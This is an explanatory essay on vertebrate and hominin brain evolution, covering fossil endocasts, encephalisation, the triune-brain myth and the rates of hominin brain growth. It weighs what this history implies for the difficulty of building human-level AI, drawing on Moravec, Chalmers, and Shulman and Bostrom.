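# Vertebrate brain evolution and the difficulty of building human-level AI

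## What the argument from brain evolution claims

Vertebrates, the animals with backbones, have had brains for more than 500 million years. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size within the last three million. Since the 1970s, some roboticists, AI researchers and philosophers have treated this history as evidence about how hard it is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

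People who argue from brain evolution disagree about how hard human-level AI is to build. Some reason that anything evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to make must be hard to build. Others point to the few million years in which the distinctively human part appeared, and conclude that this part is a small addition to an ape's brain. A third argument, which does not depend on how long evolution took, is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. These positions are less opposed than they look, and the roboticist Hans Moravec held all of them.

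The difficulty of building human-level AI depends on how the term is defined. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined it as systems that match or exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. They doubted that any machine would ever be exactly at human level in every field, since software already beats people in many. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), required only a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

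### The parts of the brain and their ages

A vertebrate brain has three main divisions. The hindbrain, next to the spinal cord, regulates breathing and heartbeat and includes the cerebellum, which helps time and correct movements. The midbrain turns the eyes and head towards sudden sights and sounds. The forebrain sits in front, and its upper part is the pallium. In mammals, most of the pallium develops into the neocortex, a layered sheet of cells that only mammals have. The neocortex makes up most of the human brain's volume. Other parts of the mammalian pallium become the hippocampus, which supports memory for places and events, and the cortex that processes smell. "Cerebral cortex" is a looser name for the neocortex together with these older regions.

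The argument relies on only a few dates. Vertebrates are over 500 million years old. A little over 300 million years ago, the amniotes (mammals, reptiles and birds) split into a line leading to mammals and a line leading to reptiles and birds. Mammals are roughly 200 million years old. The hominins, meaning humans and all extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees, separated from the chimpanzee line about six or seven million years ago, and most of the increase in their brain size came in the last three million years.

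People who use these dates often mistakenly give 300 million years as the age of the vertebrate brain. That figure dates the split within the amniotes between the lineages of birds and humans, and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) correctly uses it for their last common ancestor. By then vertebrates had had brains for some 200 million years, and those brains could already do a good deal. Bennett (2024) notes that mapping a space by its landmarks, rather than by one's own position, depends on the medial pallium or its counterpart, and concludes that early, goldfish-like vertebrates could probably do it.

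The other mistake is to treat the neocortex as new. Every living mammal has one, including the platypus, so it is about as old as mammals, and the pallium it grows from is as old as vertebrates. The neocortex had been evolving for nearly 200 million years before any hominin lived, and only its enlargement in humans is recent. A 2001 review of *Cambrian Intelligence*, a collection of papers by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, calls the cerebral cortex "relatively young", which is true in comparison with the brainstem. But anyone who thinks the neocortex is new, and assumes that it does the reasoning, will conclude that evolution produced reasoning quickly.

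### Evolution, learning and training

Evolution changes the genes of a population over generations, while lifetime learning changes the connections in a single brain after development begins. AI engineers use a third process, training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an artificial neural network so that its outputs fit a set of examples or score better on a task. For a language model, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second, so a machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS for a day performs a little under 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

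It is unclear whether training corresponds to evolution or to learning. A network usually starts from random numbers, with nothing inherited, as if it were evolving from scratch, but it improves through many small adjustments in response to data, as a learning brain does. Learning is much faster than evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope conservatively estimates that a learning brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.6 billion in a human generation of 25 years. Over the same generation, the genes of the population shift slightly, once. Comparing "500 million years" with "three months of training" therefore means very little without specifying which biological process the training replaces. Chalmers listed artificial evolution, which breeds a population of AI systems by variation and selection, separately from machine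 learning, which exposes one initial system to a suitable environment. Today's leading systems came from machine learning.

### From long duration to difficulty

Moravec gave the best-known version of this inference in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, to explain what is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement. Moravec (1991) restated it in *The Universal Robot*. He argued that our ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving in the physical world, and that large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for the job. Rational thought of the kind that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. An engineer therefore has a much more refined design to match in human vision than in human chess.

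Brooks used much longer intervals. According to the review of *Cambrian Intelligence*, photosynthetic plants appeared a billion years after life began, fish and other vertebrates appeared another billion and a half years later, and the rest followed comparatively fast. The reviewer took this to suggest that low-level interaction with the world is the hard part of intelligence, and that the intellectual activities on which AI research had concentrated are the easier part.

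Using Brooks's intervals this way is a problem because nearly all of that time passed before any animal had a nervous system. Much of it went into the chemistry of cells. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution may have spent a large share of its total effort on the molecules that supply cells with energy. Nobody building an AI has to reinvent these, since computers run on electricity. The problem affects Moravec's version less, because he counts only the period in which animals were seeing and moving.

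### From short duration to ease

The same reasoning implies that recently evolved skills should be easy to copy, and Moravec did conclude that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense". The version that matters most for AGI applies this to the whole difference between humans and other apes. Three million years is about 120,000 generations of 25 years. That seems too few for evolution to have produced many complicated new mechanisms, so whatever separates people from chimpanzees is probably a modest change to a brain that already worked.

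Moravec turned this into a timetable. He expected robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like a small mammal in the following decade, and by 2030 robots that simulate their surroundings before they act and "may be as smart as monkeys". The final, human stage seemed the easiest to him. Conventional AI research would meanwhile have perfected reasoning programs, and combining one with the monkey-like robot would produce a machine with most human abilities.

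The inference supports at most the conditional claim that, given an ape's brain, the remaining step is small. An AI laboratory has no ape's brain to start from, so the short time this step took is good news for engineers only if they already have some equivalent of the older machinery or can do without it. It is also unclear what the recent change consisted of. If people reason better than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago mainly because they inherit language, writing and schooling, then how recently reasoning became a habit is weak evidence about the brain that does it.

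### Why elapsed time does not measure difficulty

Suppose someone has forgotten the code to a bicycle lock with three dials and 1,000 possible combinations. Trying one combination each morning could take almost three years. Trying one every two seconds would take about half an hour at most, and ten friends with copies of the lock could divide up the combinations and finish in a few minutes. If each dial clicked at the right digit, the owner would need at most thirty tries. With bolt cutters, he would not need the code at all. He might also guess the code on the first morning, but that would not show that the lock was easy to guess.

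The lock is the same throughout, and the time runs from seconds to years. Evolutionary time has the same defect as a measure.

The strength of selection corresponds to how often anybody tries. Shulman and Bostrom point out that only a small portion of natural selection on Earth has favoured intelligence. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from an improved ability to learn. Much of selection also acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. So 500 million years of evolution may contain far less searching for intelligence than one would expect from its length, and a brain that changed slowly may have done so because there was little selection for change.

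The number of friends corresponds to population size. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today and about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, against fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> humans at any time before agriculture. A million years of bacterial evolution therefore includes vastly more trials than a million years of hominin evolution. This supports the view that the human step was small, since evolution cannot have searched very widely with so few individuals and generations. But it isn't conclusive, because strong selection on existing variation can produce large changes quickly. Also, chance often outweighs weak selection in small populations, so even a simple useful change can take a long time to spread.

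Engineers need not follow evolution's route. An evolving population can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. Shulman and Bostrom expect a human designer to notice this and work around it, or to set up a graded series of intelligence tests that did not exist in nature. They could not quantify how much such shortcuts would save.

I think the time an ability took to evolve is only weak evidence of how hard it is to build, if a date is all we have. Long and strong selection does give a reason to expect a good design, and good designs are hard to beat. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, explains Moravec's paradox by saying that evolution optimised people for certain tasks and that clumsy human designs struggle to outdo it. This explanation is about optimisation, for which the number of years is only a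 rough proxy.

### From existence to feasibility

Moravec had made a more optimistic argument in 1976 that does not depend on durations in the same way. He wrote that if people find something that evolved naturally, they can be confident that designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. He used flight as a comparison. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first successes, aircraft far surpassed these animals. Early aircraft had lacked power for their weight. Moravec thought AI lacked computing power, by a factor of about a million, and that the industry could close the gap in ten years. He thought human equivalence might follow in the next decade.

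Human-level AI did not follow in the next decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note on a related essay kept in AI pioneer John McCarthy's Stanford files, had already objected that the field's ideas might not suffice even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. The commentator also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence with good enough programming. This objection is compatible with the existence argument, since a working brain still proves that some arrangement of matter can think. But the brain's existence doesn't tell us how to build that arrangement, so the argument can't predict when human-level AI will arrive.

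Chalmers put the argument into premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did this, then humans can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, a much more cautious forecast than Moravec's. "Defeaters" are things that stop intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Chalmers regarded software as the main bottleneck. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

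He also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can replicate, needed an enormous amount of luck, or had a history too complex for anyone ever to duplicate. In response, he proposed adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that a critic has to deny openly that evolution worked that way. The addition addresses divine intervention but does much less to address a complex history, since a process can be mechanical at every step and still be too long to repeat. Someone who believes that long duration implies difficulty can accept Chalmers's first premise in either wording and reject the second.

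Shulman and Bostrom split that second premise into two assumptions and find a weakness in each. The first is that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not very hard for evolution. But intelligent inhabitants of any planet will find that evolution succeeded there, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. This observation selection effect makes our own existence poor evidence that the process was easy. The second assumption is that what was not hard for evolution will not be extremely hard for engineers. Support for this has to come from evidence about engineers, and as Shulman and Bostrom remark, a person with enough confidence in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument. They therefore consider a second version of the argument that relies less on human ingenuity, in which computers might become fast enough to rerun evolution's search by breeding programs. Whether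 this version succeeds depends on how much computation the search would take.

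## The vertebrate brain in the fossil record

The difficulty of repeating evolution's search depends partly on how much of the past 500 million years went into improving brains. Fossils show when brains grew larger over evolutionary time, but they show much less about how those brains worked, because brain tissue almost always decays before it can fossilise.

### Casts of the braincase

As an animal's brain grows, it leaves an imprint on the inside of the skull. After death, sediment can fill the empty braincase and harden into a cast called an endocast. Most endocasts today are virtual. Researchers X-ray the skull from many angles and use a computer to fill in the cavity. Earlier researchers often had to cut a skull open to see inside, and few museums allowed this with rare skulls.

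An endocast gives the volume of the braincase, the rough proportions of the brain's main divisions, the paths of large nerves and blood vessels and, in some mammals, the folds of the cortex. But it doesn't match the brain exactly. *From fossils to mind*, a review of these methods, notes that fluid, membranes and blood vessels fill part of the cavity even in adults. In the living Australian lungfish, the brain occupies a little over 80% of the endocast, according to *Brain – Endocast Relationship in the Australian Lungfish*. The brain usually fills more of the cavity in birds and mammals than in fishes.

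Large animals tend to have large brains, so researchers often compare species by encephalisation, which is brain size relative to what body size predicts. The usual measure is the encephalisation quotient:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (*k* × body mass<sup>*a*</sup>)

The expression in brackets is the brain mass expected for an animal of that size, with *k* and *a* estimated from living species. An EQ of 1 means the brain is as large as expected, and an EQ of 0.5 means it is half the expected size. Mahon (2024) warns in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* that EQ depends on the reference group and on *a*, which ranges from about 0.55 to 0.8 across studies.

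Palaeontologists have to estimate body mass from bones, and errors in those estimates also affect EQ. Earlier studies of whales found a jump in EQ around 34 million years ago. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, argue that this jump was spurious and resulted from inconsistent methods of estimating body size for whales from before and after that date.

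No endocast preserves cell types or circuits. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* gives an estimate of 3.6 million cortical neurons for *Hadrocodium*, a close relative of the first mammals, but the calculation assumes that the animal followed scaling rules derived from living species. Brain size is also a poor guide to behaviour. Mahon points out that gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams.

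### From the first vertebrates to the amniotes

Most of the evidence about the earliest vertebrate brains comes from living animals. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 500 million years ago, have a hindbrain, a midbrain and a forebrain, as we do. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor had all three. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* reports that recent studies trace the neocortex's basic connections, and its layout for sensing and movement, back to the beginning of vertebrate evolution. Anatomists used to think that the pallium of fishes and amphibians dealt mainly with smell and contained nothing comparable to the neocortex.

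Fossils show that a brain's outward form can change very little over long periods. *The First Virtual Cranial Endocast of a Lungfish* describes a species from the Late Devonian, which ended about 359 million years ago. The species' endocast resembles the brain of the living Australian lungfish.

The oldest well-preserved vertebrate brain belongs to *Coccocephalus*, a ray-finned fish that lived about 319 million years ago. In *Exceptional fossil preservation and evolution of the ray-finned fish brain* (2023), Figueroa, Goodvin and colleagues describe scanning the only known specimen, a skull from a coal mine in Lancashire. Inside they found a symmetrical object, denser than the surrounding rock, with three regions corresponding roughly to the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. Nerves ran from it to the matching holes in the skull. The brain was smaller than the skull cavity and differed from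 it in shape. It may have shrunk after death, but the nerves were still attached, which limits how much it could have shrunk.

The specimen also shows that living ray-finned fish are an unreliable guide to the forebrain of the first bony fish. In every living ray-finned fish, the upper walls of the developing forebrain fold outwards and form two solid lobes. *Coccocephalus* had hollow lobes, as sharks, lungfish and land vertebrates do, so the solid forebrain must have evolved after the *Coccocephalus* lineage branched off.

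*Coccocephalus*, which is not one of our ancestors, lived at about the time the amniotes appeared, some 320 million years ago according to *The reptilian brain* (Naumann, Ondracek and colleagues, 2015). A new membrane around the embryo allowed amniotes to develop out of water.

### The first enlargement in mammals

In the earliest animals on the mammalian branch of the evolutionary tree, parts of the braincase did not turn to bone, so estimates of their brain size are imprecise. The first detailed view of the brain comes from the cynodonts, a group that appeared about 260 million years ago and includes mammals. *Fossil Evidence on Origin of the Mammalian Brain* (Rowe, Macrini and Luo, 2011) gives early cynodonts EQs of about 0.16 to 0.23. Their forebrains were narrow, and their olfactory bulbs, which receive signals from the nose, were small.

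*Aspects of gorgonopsian paleobiology and evolution* compares the endocast of a gorgonopsian, one of the sabre-toothed predators that lived before the dinosaurs, with those of its relatives. It concludes that brain shape and volume changed little until the mammaliaforms, the group made up of mammals and their closest extinct relatives.

Rowe and colleagues scanned the skulls of two mammaliaforms that lived in China in the Early Jurassic, roughly 200 million years ago. *Morganucodon* had an EQ of about 0.32, roughly 40% above the highest value for early cynodonts. The olfactory bulbs and the cortex that processes smell had grown most. The cerebellum was larger too, and the cortex now covered the midbrain. *Hadrocodium*, which is more closely related to living mammals, had an EQ of about 0.5, within the range of living mammals. Most of the further increase was again in the areas that process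 smell.

The value for *Hadrocodium* illustrates Mahon's warning. The animal weighed about 2 grams and had a brain of about 0.045 millilitres. Of two common formulas for mammals, one uses *k* = 0.12 and *a* = 0.67, and the other uses *k* = 0.055 and *a* = 0.74. The first gives *Hadrocodium* an EQ of about 0.24 and the second about 0.5. The EQs from Rowe and colleagues are therefore useful for comparing their own fossils with one another, but comparing them with EQs from a study that used a different formula could suggest a large change where none had happened.

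Discover's *Mammals' Big Brains Started with Better Sense of Smell* (2011) reported that many researchers had expected the neocortex to grow first. The fossils do not show exactly when it grew. The groove that separates the neocortex from the smell cortex is not visible on either endocast, so Rowe and colleagues relied partly on *Castorocauda*, a different animal that lived about 165 million years ago and left impressions of thick fur. In living mammals, hair follicles contain touch receptors, whose signals help to form a map of the body in the neocortex during development. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a furry relative of *Morganucodon* probably had a neocortex with such a map, but the evidence is indirect.

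Rowe and colleagues suggest that better smell, touch and coordination drove the first increase and that smell drove most of the second. Endocasts are good evidence for which regions grew, but much weaker evidence for why. The number of increases is also open to revision. *An Evolutionary Microcircuit Approach to the Neural Basis of High Dimensional Sensory Processing in Olfaction* describes one expansion about 230 million years ago and another about 210 million years ago, and treats *Morganucodon* and *Hadrocodium* both as examples of the later one. It adds that for about 140 million years afterwards, few mammaliaforms grew larger than a shrew or a small rodent.

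### Bodies before brains

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out the dinosaurs, apart from birds. Placental mammals, the group that includes humans, soon evolved much larger bodies. In the 1970s, the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed that their brains at first only kept pace with their bodies, and grew larger relative to their bodies only later. Smaers and colleagues inferred in 2021 that relative brain size rose after the extinction, though their data did not include fossils from the Paleocene, the first ten million years after the extinction.

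Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, filled this gap with newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado. They added 34 scans, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), to existing data. Their version of EQ also accounted for how closely the species were related.

Bertrand and colleagues found that relative brain size fell in the Paleocene because bodies grew faster than brains. The areas for smell and for controlling eye movements showed no marked relative increase, so they infer that most of the added tissue was in regions that help run a larger body. In the Eocene, relative brain size rose well above its earlier level. The neocortex came to cover more of the brain's surface, while the olfactory bulbs became a smaller part of the brain. The result held when the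 team varied the family tree, the body mass estimates and the date of placental origins.

The Eocene increase happened separately in several groups, including primates, rodents, carnivores and the hoofed mammals from which whales descend. Some lineages had further increases much later. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* finds two such increases in the elephant line, in the late Oligocene and early Miocene, roughly 25 to 20 million years ago.

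Bertrand and colleagues attribute the delay to weak competition after the extinction, when food and space were plentiful and a large brain may have used more energy than its benefits justified. Once ecosystems had filled up, sharper senses and more flexible behaviour became worth the extra energy. The order of events fits this account, though other causes could have produced the same order. In any case, mammals did not evolve larger brains simply because more time passed.

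### The triune brain

A popular account of brain evolution is much tidier. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that humans have a "triune" brain, built up in three layers. The innermost was a reptilian brain for instinct and routine behaviour, made up mainly of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, which are clusters of cells deep in the forebrain that help to select movements. In his account, early mammals added a limbic system for emotion, and later mammals added the neocortex for reasoning. MacLean compared the three to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. The astronomer Carl Sagan later popularized the idea with his image of a crocodile's brain inside every human skull.

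Comparative neuroanatomists reject this sequence because the supposedly newer layers have counterparts in animals that should lack them, and the first layer is older than reptiles. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia. Reptiles have a simple cortex with three layers of cells, while most of the neocortex has six. *The telencephalon of tetrapods in evolution* concludes that both structures probably derive from the same ancestral one.

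The old parts have also kept changing. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports that the human brainstem contains clusters of cells that do not appear in other species, and that the cerebellum expanded alongside the cortex. In *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research measured gene activity in over 280,000 cells from the brain of a bearded dragon, an Australian lizard, and sorted the neurons into 233 types. When they compared these with data from mice, they found that the two animals share broad classes of neurons, within which some types were similar and others had diverged. Most regions contain a mixture of old and new types, whereas the differences would be concentrated in the new parts if mammals had simply added them on top of a reptile's brain.

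MacLean's division of labour is also inaccurate. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson note in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) that emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system, and that the hippocampus, which MacLean's followers counted as limbic, is mainly a memory structure. They compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with altered proportions rather than a new organ.

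The neocortex evolved as part of a system for smelling, touching and moving, and it still works through constant exchange with older regions. The triune account matters for AI because it makes reasoning look instead like a separate module that evolution added late to a finished animal. It implies that an engineer could build the module and leave out the rest. Engineers may still find a way to build reasoning separately, but the history of the brain provides no example of this.

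### Time without enlargement

On the dates above, about 90 million years passed between the amniote split and the first expansion on the mammalian side. Another 140 million or so passed between *Hadrocodium* and the Eocene, by which time relative brain size was lower than it had been in mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs. So for roughly 230 of the last 320 million years, there is no sign of a lasting increase in relative brain size on the line leading to humans. This pattern fits well with Shulman and Bostrom's point that only a small part of natural selection favoured intelligence. Counting all 320 million years as a search for better brains probably overstates how much searching took place.

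The size of the overstatement is unclear, because a brain can improve without growing. For example, all placental mammals have a corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex, but marsupials and egg-laying mammals do not. It therefore probably arose after placentals and marsupials separated, about 150 million years ago, and before the living placental groups diverged. This was during the second long interval without lasting enlargement, when endocasts show little change in relative brain size. The mammalian brain may have improved in many other ways that left no trace in bone.

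The same evidence weakens the argument that human reasoning is easy to build because it evolved recently. If reasoning depends on the neocortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia, most of the evolution behind it happened before the first hominins appeared.

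## The growth of the hominin brain in fossil skulls

The first hominins already had a complete ape's brain, and the most visible change after that was in its size. Palaeontologists have dated a few hundred hominin skulls that are complete enough to give an endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these figures:

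| Species | Years ago | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus sediba* | 2 million | 420 | – | 1 |
| *Homo habilis* | over 2 million to 1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
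| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000 or earlier to 40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | roughly 50,000–10,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |
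| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 465–560 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 | – | 1 |

The range for people today must be too narrow, since Mahon gives modern brain masses of 1,100 to 1,800 grams. Many of the older averages come from only a few skulls, and even measurements of the same skull can differ by method. The volume of one skull from Ngawi in Java was 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital scan.

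For the first few million years, hominin brains hardly grew. The earliest were a little smaller than those of living chimpanzees, which average 405 ml, and those of *Australopithecus* were only about a tenth larger. According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, *Australopithecus* had a brain about as large as expected for a primate of its body size, and brain size began to rise steeply with *Homo* around 2.5 million years ago. Mahon reports that this growth followed body weight closely at first and became more independent of it in the last 500,000 years.

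The last two rows show that brain growth was not universal. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, and *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had brains about as large as those of *Australopithecus* when other hominins had brains nearly three times that size. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either species belongs in *Homo* and suggest that their lineages kept small brains.

### Two periods of growth

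*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. Where the studies disagreed about a skull's volume or age, Gingerich took the median. He left out children, *Homo naledi*, *Homo floresiensis* and the large-toothed relatives of *Australopithecus*, and did not sort the remaining skulls into species. He then averaged the volumes in intervals of 100,000 years, roughly the error on a typical date.

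To tell growth from aimless fluctuation, Gingerich compared rates of change over short and long intervals. If brain size rises steadily, the rate is the same over 100,000 years as over a million. If it fluctuates around a fixed value, the changes cancel out, and the measured rate falls in proportion to the length of the interval. A random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down, lies halfway between, with a rate that falls as the square root of the interval. He found four phases:

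- 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago: little net change
- 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago: growth
- 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago: little net change
- 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago: growth

The turning points are not sharp, and neighbouring phases overlap by several hundred thousand years. An independent analysis cited in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives some support to the date for the start of growth, putting it at about 2.1 million years ago. Gingerich found no simple explanation in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour for any of the turning points.

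The pattern also depends on the width of the intervals. With intervals of 50,000 years, Gingerich could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from a random walk. With intervals of 200,000 years, he could still detect growth but could no longer distinguish the two static phases from a random walk. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) argues that a weak but persistent push towards larger brains would produce this result, because random ups and downs would hide the push over short periods.

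### Growth within species or between them

Gingerich did not assign his skulls to species, so his growth phases have two possible explanations. Brains may have grown gradually within each species, or each species may have kept roughly the same brain size until one with larger brains replaced it.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to determine whether brains grew within species or larger brains arrived only with new species. They collected 285 skulls and split each skull's date into the average date of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. If brains grew within species, the individual's difference from the average should predict brain size; if larger brains arrived only with new species, the species' average date should. They also controlled for body mass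 and how closely the species were related.

Later members of a hominin species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, and the increase was faster in more recent species. It was slight in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict brain size.

One weakness is that 184 of the skulls had no associated body mass, so the team assigned each a random value from those known for its species. This would hide some of any link between body and brain size within a species, so some of the apparent brain growth might be due to larger bodies. Püschel and colleagues reply in effect that the link is weak within living primate species too.

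Tattersall and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined the skulls region by region, without a statistical test. They see no consistent growth in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Two skulls from 1.6 million years ago measure 804 and 848 ml, one from 1.4 to 1.2 million years ago measures 1,067 ml, and one from about 900,000 years ago measures only 700 to 800 ml. Then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears with an average above 1,200 ml. They conclude that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species, and that competition between species is a more likely cause than anything that happened within them, such as individuals outwitting their neighbours.

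The skulls from Java show how much of this disagreement depends on how the fossils are classified. The oldest group, from Sangiran, has an average brain volume of 917 ml. The Trinil skullcap, about 800,000 years old, measures 940 ml. A later group from Sambungmacan averages 986 ml, and the youngest, from Ngandong, averages 1,148 ml at about 110,000 years old. If all of them are *Homo erectus*, brain size clearly grew within a species, and Tattersall and colleagues accept this as a possible exception. But they suspect that the Ngandong skulls belong to a different species, in which case the largest increase would coincide with a change of species.

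The trend in brain size among the Java skulls also depends on how they are dated. Around 1960, anthropologists thought that the Sangiran, Trinil and Ngandong skulls all came from the same part of the Ice Age, and on those dates there was no trend.

To account for these problems, Püschel and colleagues ran their models on 1,000 versions of the data, each time drawing a date at random from the range possible for each skull, and a species at random from those researchers had proposed for the disputed ones. They also tried merging species that some researchers consider the same. The result held in both tests. However, this procedure can't correct for species nobody has recognised, and Tattersall and colleagues think there are several. If one name covers two successive species, and the later one had larger brains, the difference will appear in the model as growth within a species.

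The anatomist Arthur Keith proposed a minimum brain volume of 750 ml for membership of *Homo*. If researchers use brain size to decide which species a skull belongs to, even a gradual increase will appear as steps between species.

The statistical evidence favours growth within species. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that an earlier analysis by Du and colleagues also attributed 64% to 88% of the increase to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. They add that the same pressure could have enlarged brains within each species and helped the larger-brained species outlast the others. On either account, brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and eastern Asia, so it is unlikely that enlargement depended on one lucky accident in our own line, unless the accident happened in an ancestor that all three lineages shared.

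### Recent shrinkage

The growth in brain size may have reversed. According to the figures in the table, the average human brain has shrunk by 169 ml, or about 11%, since the late Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues say 12.7%, which is the same loss as a share of today's average. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at 100 to 150 ml in the last 10,000 years, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* adds that it was larger than the accompanying decrease in body size would predict. Gingerich's series ends with only a slight reduction.

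Researchers disagree about whether brains shrank this much, and the older average comes from only 29 skulls. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap, but men or large-bodied populations may be overrepresented among those skulls, which could explain part of it.

The cause of the apparent shrinkage is also unclear. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that language and symbolic thought let people think better with less brain tissue, after which large brains became a waste of energy. This fits poorly with the timing, because they date symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago, and the skulls with the largest average brain size are at most half that age. If the shrinkage is real, farming and writing appeared while brains were getting smaller.

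### How fast the growth was

Three million years is a very long time for natural selection, though it is short compared with the roughly 230 million years in which the line leading to humans shows no lasting increase in relative brain size.

Suppose that brain size tripled in three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years. The average growth per generation is then

ln 3 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 0.0000092, or about 0.0009%.

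At a growth rate of 0.0009% per generation, a brain of 1,000 ml would gain less than a hundredth of a millilitre each generation. Biologists usually compare such rates with the variation among individuals. Within our species, the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so this rate is about 0.00009 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich's estimate from the skulls is almost the same, at roughly 0.0001.

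In field studies of living populations, by contrast, the median change from one generation to the next is about 0.15 standard deviations, according to Gingerich. For brain size that would be 1.5%, or 15 ml in a brain of 1,000 ml, which is over 1,600 times the long-run rate. If brains had grown by 1.5% every generation, they would have tripled in 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Even if all the growth happened in Gingerich's two growth phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, it took more than 600 times as long as it would have at that rate.

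No lineage could keep up that pace for long, because most of these steps cancel out. Gingerich also extrapolated a one-generation rate for hominin brains of 0.152 standard deviations per generation, but this figure is sensitive to noise in the data. It fell to 0.009 when he averaged the skulls in 100,000-year intervals, and to 0.003 when he also smoothed the averages. Even the lowest figure is about 30 times the long-run rate.

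Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, calculated how much selection the growth required. They first tested whether it could be explained by random drift, which occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Using estimates of genetic variation and population size, they found that brains had grown more than expected from drift, by 3.4 standard deviations in one model and 2.1 in another. But the selection needed to sustain the growth was slight. They estimated that a 10% larger brain would have led to roughly 0.1% more offspring, while the average for body size and similar traits in wild populations is closer to 3%. Applying their formula to the rate in the worked example gives an even weaker effect of about 0.01%.

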